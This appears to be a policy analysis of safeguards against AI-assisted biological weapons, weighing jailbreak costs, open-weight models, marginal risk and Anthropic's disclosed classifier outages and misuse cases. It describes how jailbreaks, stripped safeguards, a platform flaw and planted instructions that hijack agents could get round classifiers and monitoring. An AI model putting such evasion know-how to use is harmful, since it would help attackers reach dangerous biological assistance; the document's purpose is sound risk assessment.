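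He may also succeed even when a search for universal jailbreaks finds none. Suppose there are 1,000 jailbreaks, each of which works on a different 2% of questions. None is close to universal, but he can expect an answer after about 50 attempts, which would cost $5 at ten cents each. The real figures for Claude and GPT could be much higher, and 50 attempts might get his account banned, which FAR.AI's prices don't account for. But a single answer could still be very cheap even if a universal jailbreak costs more than $14,200.

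FAR.AI's selection process removes the evidence that would settle this. FAR.AI stops testing a jailbreak that works on only three of the first eight requests in a domain, although it might give someone with one question a better than one-in-three chance of getting an answer. Half of the requests in the full test are technical questions, and the other half state a harmful purpose more openly. A jailbreak that got answers to all 36 technical questions in a domain and 17 of the 36 more open requests would fall just short of the threshold. It would still be very useful to a trained person, who has no reason to mention his purpose.

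FAR.AI already records whether each attack succeeded on each request, so it could probably calculate how much effort an attacker needs to get one answer. The most informative figure would be the effort needed to get a first useful answer to each question. The questions that take the least effort should be listed separately, because an average would hide them.

Timm and colleagues don't check whether the answers are correct, so a novice might pay for a jailbreak that gives him bad advice. They cite recent research that found jailbreaks reduce a model's ability less as models improve. If that holds, Anthropic can rely less on its argument that jailbroken answers are usually poor.

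For persistent guidance, the price is too low in one respect, because it covers finding a jailbreak but not replacing it once it is repaired. Replacements may not add much. If a company repaired each jailbreak after a week and each new one cost $100, a novice would spend about $900 over two months. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and aren't market prices.

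### What other developers have claimed

In August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. Their case for releasing the models therefore depended on safeguards. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compared what they had published and found no complete safety case.

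| Company | Safeguards against misuse by users | Claimed protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers, with a reasonable outline and decent evidence | Against most attackers, including organised criminals, but not many insiders |
| OpenAI | Classifiers, with a reasonable outline and decent evidence | Risk "sufficiently minimized", with no detail |
| Google DeepMind | Classifiers, with almost no information | A fairly low level on a scale from RAND, which Stein-Perlman believes but thinks inadequate |
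| xAI | "Filters", with no account of what they are | Against motivated attackers other than states, which Stein-Perlman finds very implausible |

The four companies thus assumed roughly the same attacker, an extremist without state backing. That description covers both novices and trained professionals, and it doesn't specify how much help either needs. Stein-Perlman's comparison covers whether the classifiers are robust and always on, but not whether they have to stop a two-month project or a single answer. Anthropic at least stated its assumption about persistent guidance, so outsiders can dispute it.

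Stein-Perlman describes the companies' shared plan as using classifiers to block dangerous answers, and doesn't mention account bans or identity checks. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary company uses both and also makes reports to the police. Blocking is the right priority for brief guidance, but a company that worries mainly about persistent guidance loses a good deal of protection if it neglects account bans and identity checks.

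FAR.AI's tests have since provided some of the missing evidence on classifiers. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, which supports Stein-Perlman's fairly good opinion of both companies' safeguards. xAI had said that an earlier model, Grok 4, answered only 1% of harmful requests even when someone used a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model would answer some direct questions about a chemical weapon, but allowed that xAI's safeguards might be "narrow but effective". The results for Grok 4.5 fit that description, since its safeguards held in biology and failed in the other four domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards did the same, and this outside test revealed more than Google DeepMind's own 2025 report.

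These tests address only one of the four claims in a safety case, that the safeguards deny attackers the help they need. They don't show what help attackers need or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Timm and colleagues say that a full safety case would also need detailed risk modelling and a broader approach to security.

### Less guarded and open models

An attacker refused by one model can try another, and the easiest to use may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Steph Guerra of RAND said in an October 2026 interview that her team had tested several such models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of leading closed models. She called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". Tamper-resistant safeguards would help, but she doubts anyone will achieve them.

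An open model with its safeguards stripped out suits persistent guidance very well. No classifier interrupts the user, nobody can close his account, and no company sees his questions. The extra time *E*(*r*) in the calculation above therefore falls almost to zero, however many answers he wants. Hosted models with weak safeguards suit him less well, because the developer can still fix the jailbreak or notice him. FAR.AI's results suggest that open models are also more likely than hosted ones to be the gap in protection against biological weapons.

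How much this weakens the case for safeguards on closed models depends on what "quite comparable" means. A model slightly behind the best may be good enough for a novice but not for a trained person who is missing one difficult step. Guerra's description is too general to settle this. Testing models on the hardest questions would be more informative than comparing their average scores.

Guerra also points out that getting information from a model is one small step toward an attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. This is a good reason not to treat every open model as a disaster, but it doesn't help much in comparing models, since the later steps are equally hard whichever model the attacker uses.

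### Marginal and absolute risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that one company's model adds to existing risk, including the risk from other models. *Absolute risk* is the total. Suppose a novice's chance of success is 1% without AI, 15% with an open model stripped of its safeguards, and 20% with the best closed model if it has no safeguards. If the closed model had perfect safeguards, he would use the open one instead, and his chance would fall from 20% to 15%. The safeguards would remove all 5 percentage points of marginal risk but leave 14 of the 19 points that AI as a whole has added.

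The balance may be very different for a trained person. Suppose he succeeds 5% of the time without AI, 8% with the open model and 50% with the best closed one. Safeguards that leave him with only the open model then remove 42 of the 45 percentage points the closed model would have added. On these invented figures, the objection that attackers can go elsewhere is strong against safeguards aimed at persistent guidance but weak against those aimed at brief guidance. A company that accepts the objection should therefore worry more about single answers from its best model.

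Clymer and colleagues calculate marginal risk by subtracting the risk in a world without the company's assistant from the risk with it. The world without it presumably still contains other companies' models. As those models improve or lose their safeguards, the amount subtracted grows and the company's own contribution shrinks, so its safety case would become easier to make as the world became more dangerous.

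Marginal risk is also a misleading measure when several companies rely on it. If two of them released equally capable models without safeguards, each could correctly say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, since attackers would use the other. Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring against a fixed 2023 baseline, so the help from all models released since then counts as added harm.

Some companies have reserved the right to base their safeguards on marginal risk. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI's 2025 framework let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its measures might depend on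 whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy at the time also let it lower its safeguards, but required it to then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. xAI had no such clause.

OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but the judgement about overall risk depends on the threat model. If a rival offered an unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards could become almost irrelevant to a novice but still keep a trained person from the one answer he lacked. If OpenAI considered only persistent guidance, it could conclude that loosening its safeguards was harmless.

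Stein-Perlman regards misuse through hosted models as a relatively small problem, partly because a company only has to keep its model from helping more than open, stolen and badly guarded ones do. This is a reasonable view of what one company can achieve, but a government has to deal with the absolute risk, which stricter safeguards on the best closed models can't reduce below the level set by open ones. A government can lower the risk from every model at once by making the other steps of an attack harder, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In the calculation by Clymer and colleagues, such a measure reduces the chance of success with or without AI, so it works against the novice with an open model and may also stop the trained person after an AI has answered his question.

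## Recorded misuse and safeguard failures, read under both threat models

Anthropic has disclosed two failures that let people use its models without biological classifiers, and five cases in which scientists used or tried to use Claude for research that could help a weapons programme. These records show what happens outside trials and red-teaming exercises, but they probably over-represent prolonged use, because someone who keeps returning to a model is easier to notice than someone who uses it once.

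### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic uses outside vendors to recruit people who talk to its models and judge the answers. Its biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with them, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

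The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers flagged, so reviewers had nothing to see. After finding the error, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the messages people had sent during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the security side of the company's report, specifies that the search covered the transcripts Anthropic had retained.

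The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use, meaning the content could serve peaceful or harmful ends.

This result is more reassuring about ordinary contractors than about red-teamers, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous answers and an attacker in that job would look much like his colleagues. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and The Next Web adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If one transcript came from an attacker, there was a 92% chance that staff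 did not read it. If five did, there was about a two-in-three chance that staff read none of them. Reading the other 348 would have taken little effort relative to the size of this gap, although a reader might not have been able to tell an attacker from a diligent employee.

### Why short conversations are only partly reassuring

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. That reason depends on Anthropic's assumption that attackers need persistent guidance.

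If the assumption is right, this is a good reason not to worry about any single conversation, but a novice could have had many. The 133 million exchanges average 2,660 per person, or about eight a day for eleven months. Some contractors no doubt did far more than others, but plenty must have used the models often enough to fit in sixty questions of their own, each in a separate short conversation. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to group the conversations by person, as stateful monitoring does, because their length alone can't show it.

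The search for harmful content closes much of this gap. Suppose it had only a 10% chance of flagging any one question about a weapon. A novice who asked sixty questions in separate conversations would have had six transcripts flagged on average, with about a 0.2% chance of having none flagged. Unless he worked as a red-teamer, his flagged transcripts would have been among the 62 that staff read in full. So the review is fairly strong evidence that no ordinary contractor got persistent guidance, even if the search missed most of the questions.

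The same search would have missed someone with one question nine times in ten. The short length of the conversations isn't reassuring under this threat model either, because three exchanges are enough for a trained chemist to ask his question, clear up a misunderstanding and get an answer. At most, he would have had to get past the model's refusal training. If brief guidance is the main danger, the gap gave 50,000 people eleven months to obtain it, and Anthropic can say little in reply except that it looked afterwards and found nothing clearly concerning.

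Other reasons to think the gap did little harm don't depend on how much help an attacker needs. Very few people want to make such weapons. If one person in a million does, a random group of 50,000 has about a 5% chance of including at least one. If one in 100,000 does, the chance is 39%. Contractors are not quite a random group, since someone might take the job to get access. But Anthropic did not know about the gap, so an outsider could hardly have planned to use it. A contractor could have discovered it only by asking the kind of question the classifiers should have blocked.

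The models' limited abilities also reduce the risk, mainly from brief guidance. If Anthropic's 2025 models were as weak as it believes, a trained person would have gained little from them in the first seven or eight months of the gap. This reassurance doesn't extend to the first months of 2026, when the models were better.

### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

The contractors in the April 2026 incident got their key to Claude Mythos Preview by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform. The Next Web reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, during which the model ran without biological classifiers that block content. The contractors did not get the model's weights or any customer data.

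According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably did not use the model for weapons, and would worry much more that someone had collected its answers to train a competing model.

Two weeks of help would cover only about a quarter of a novice's two-month project, but it is still a lot. Participants in the eight-week laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. At that rate, he would send about 320 in two weeks, many times the dozens that Anthropic has in mind. He could finish his planning and desk research and get advice on his first failed experiments. After that he would be on his own, and whether he could finish would depend on how many of his later problems he had foreseen.

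A trained person missing one step would need only an afternoon, leaving thirteen days to check the answer and ask again if it was wrong. He would also have been using Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Under the brief-guidance threat model, this incident may therefore have been more dangerous per person than the much larger gap, although it involved only a few people.

Anthropic responded fast, but almost all of the exposure came before anyone there knew about it. The 90 minutes it took to shut the contractors out added less than half a percent to the two weeks of exposure. Unauthorised access of this length isn't unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

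If Anthropic noticed such a leak within two days, a novice would lose most of the help, but a trained person would still have plenty of time. To stop him, Anthropic would have to prevent the leak or keep the classifiers running on every route to the model, including those meant only for its own staff and contractors.

### The revised rating

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap on the human-feedback platforms was still open. It now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February, with respect to known chemical and biological weapons, from very low to low. Clubic gives the new wording as low but not negligible.

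Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low in August, for a different reason. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The size of the revision is unclear, because thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low". If the gap was very unlikely to have increased the risk, Anthropic probably raised the rating because, as it wrote, the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and says that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely rather than found a jailbreak.

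How much an unknown gap matters depends on how long it lasts and how long an attacker needs. A classifier outage of one evening is little help to a novice who needs months of guidance, but it is long enough for someone with a single question. Short outages are probably more common than long ones, and if Anthropic could miss one that lasted eleven months, it could easily miss one that lasted an hour. Discovering the eleven-month outage should therefore raise the estimated risk more for someone who worries about brief guidance than for someone who worries about prolonged guidance.

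Outsiders have little independent evidence on this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was, by its own description, relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of these reports, but The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not done so. The finding of no clearly concerning misuse thus comes from the company whose safeguards failed. An outside reviewer could usefully start with the red-teaming transcripts that nobody read.

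### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Business Standard (2026) summarises the five biological cases. Anthropic banned the accounts in all of them.

| Subject | Who used Claude | Recorded use | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Researchers with links to a military institute | A request for help with a grant application | Nothing, because the classifier blocked the request |
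| Bird flu | A researcher outside the United States | Thousands of messages over several weeks | Mostly data analysis and study design, with limited uplift by Anthropic's estimate |
| Orthopoxviruses | The customer of an account reseller, for a state-associated laboratory | About an hour | A complete grant application |
| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A project to find medicines | A collection of data and a design system |
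| Toxins | A researcher with links to a national programme | Several projects | Computational work and help with progress reports |

The bird flu case comes closest to persistent guidance. The researcher kept using Claude for weeks to plan studies, interpret experiments and write. Anthropic expects a weapon-maker to follow this pattern, but assumes far fewer messages.

In other ways he doesn't fit Anthropic's assumption, which is about non-experts who can't manage without constant advice. Scripps News reports that the people in these cases were working scientists. Such a person may use a model every day because it saves time, but might manage without it. His thousands of messages show that long use happens, but not that he needed the model's help.

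Anthropic said it could not be certain whether the people it identified meant harm or were doing legitimate research. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes its description of them as using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That description would also cover a good deal of vaccine research. Two of the five cases involve grant applications, and someone secretly making a weapon has little reason to apply for a grant. The cases are therefore better evidence of how biologists use Claude than of how attackers would use it.

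These cases show that the number of messages is a poor measure of help. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages and got limited uplift, while the orthopoxvirus customer got a hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan in about an hour. The comparison is rough, because a grant application is very different from a weapon and the two people used different models. Much of the difference probably comes from the models. The orthopoxvirus customer had Claude Opus 5, while the classifiers had kept the bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models.

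That restriction may have done more than a ban would have. It left him with weeks of access to an AI that couldn't do expert-level biology. A novice might still have learned a lot from it, but a trained person who lacked a difficult step probably wouldn't have learned that step from it. In this case the classifiers seem to have protected better against brief guidance than against persistent guidance, the reverse of what we would expect from Anthropic's threat model.

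The case also casts some doubt on how well monitoring works against persistent users. If he sent 1,000 messages himself, and each had a 2% chance of getting him caught, he would almost certainly have lost his account within the first few hundred. For an even chance of lasting all 1,000, the risk per message could be no more than about one in 1,500. Most of his messages may have been harmless, or Anthropic may have noticed him early and closed the account later. Still, the case suggests that a long series of queries doesn't guarantee early detection when the user is a scientist doing what looks like science.

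In the chikungunya case, the user reached Claude through an intermediary platform that passed rejected requests on to other companies' models with looser safeguards. The platform's operator later regained access using new identities. Someone refused by Claude may therefore still get an answer from another model, and a ban may be only a minor setback for an organised service.

### How long use gets into the record

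Long use is much easier to detect than a single question, so these cases don't show that attackers mostly need persistent guidance. Suppose that 100 people each ask a model one dangerous question and ten people each ask sixty. If a monitor has a 2% chance of catching each question, it will catch about two of the 100 and seven of the ten. The company would then have mostly long cases on file, although ten times as many people had wanted a single answer. There is also about a 13% chance that it would have no short cases at all.

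Anthropic reports that it caught several other kinds of attack, which used compromised accounts or keys, only by comparing many requests over time. It is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can make more of these comparisons. That should help it find people who come back, but not someone who asks a single harmless-looking question, because there are no other requests to compare it with.

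The way Anthropic looked for cases also affects who appears in them. It identified about 35 research efforts by reviewing 30 days of activity with links to institutions in adversarial states. Most were civilian, though some had dual-use potential. A search like that finds scientists at foreign institutes but would miss a lone novice with an ordinary account in a permitted country, however long he used the model. Anthropic then chose which cases to publish, and it says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

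Short use is sometimes recorded. The chikungunya request was recorded because the classifier blocked it, which meant the user had failed. The hour of work on orthopoxviruses went through an account that served more than a dozen customers, and Anthropic probably had much more than that hour to go on. The short case that would matter most, in which one person with his own account gets one useful answer at the first attempt, involves neither a blocked request nor a shared account.

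The same difficulty affects an argument Anthropic makes about hijacked agents. An attacker might plant instructions that take over another customer's agent, one exempt from the classifiers, and set it to work on a weapon. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that this is extremely unlikely to give meaningful help, because anyone who could hijack such agents reliably could already make money by using them for free computing, and no large operation of that kind seems to have succeeded. This is a clever argument against persistent guidance, which would need a hijack that keeps working. It applies less to someone who needs to hijack one agent once, because a method that works only once wouldn't be profitable and nobody would expect to have heard of it.

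None of this shows that brief cases are common. The record would look much the same whether there were none or fifty, so it is weak evidence for either view. Few people want such weapons, which is still a good reason to expect few cases.

The review of the human-feedback platforms was a better test than the September cases because Anthropic searched short conversations as well as long ones and didn't wait for someone to look suspicious. Anthropic could run the same kind of search over a month of ordinary biology traffic on its most capable models. An automated search could cover every conversation, while reading a random sample by hand would not work. If one conversation in a million came from an attacker, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including it. To learn how many single questions the search misses, Anthropic could plant expert-written test questions in the traffic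 and count how many it finds.
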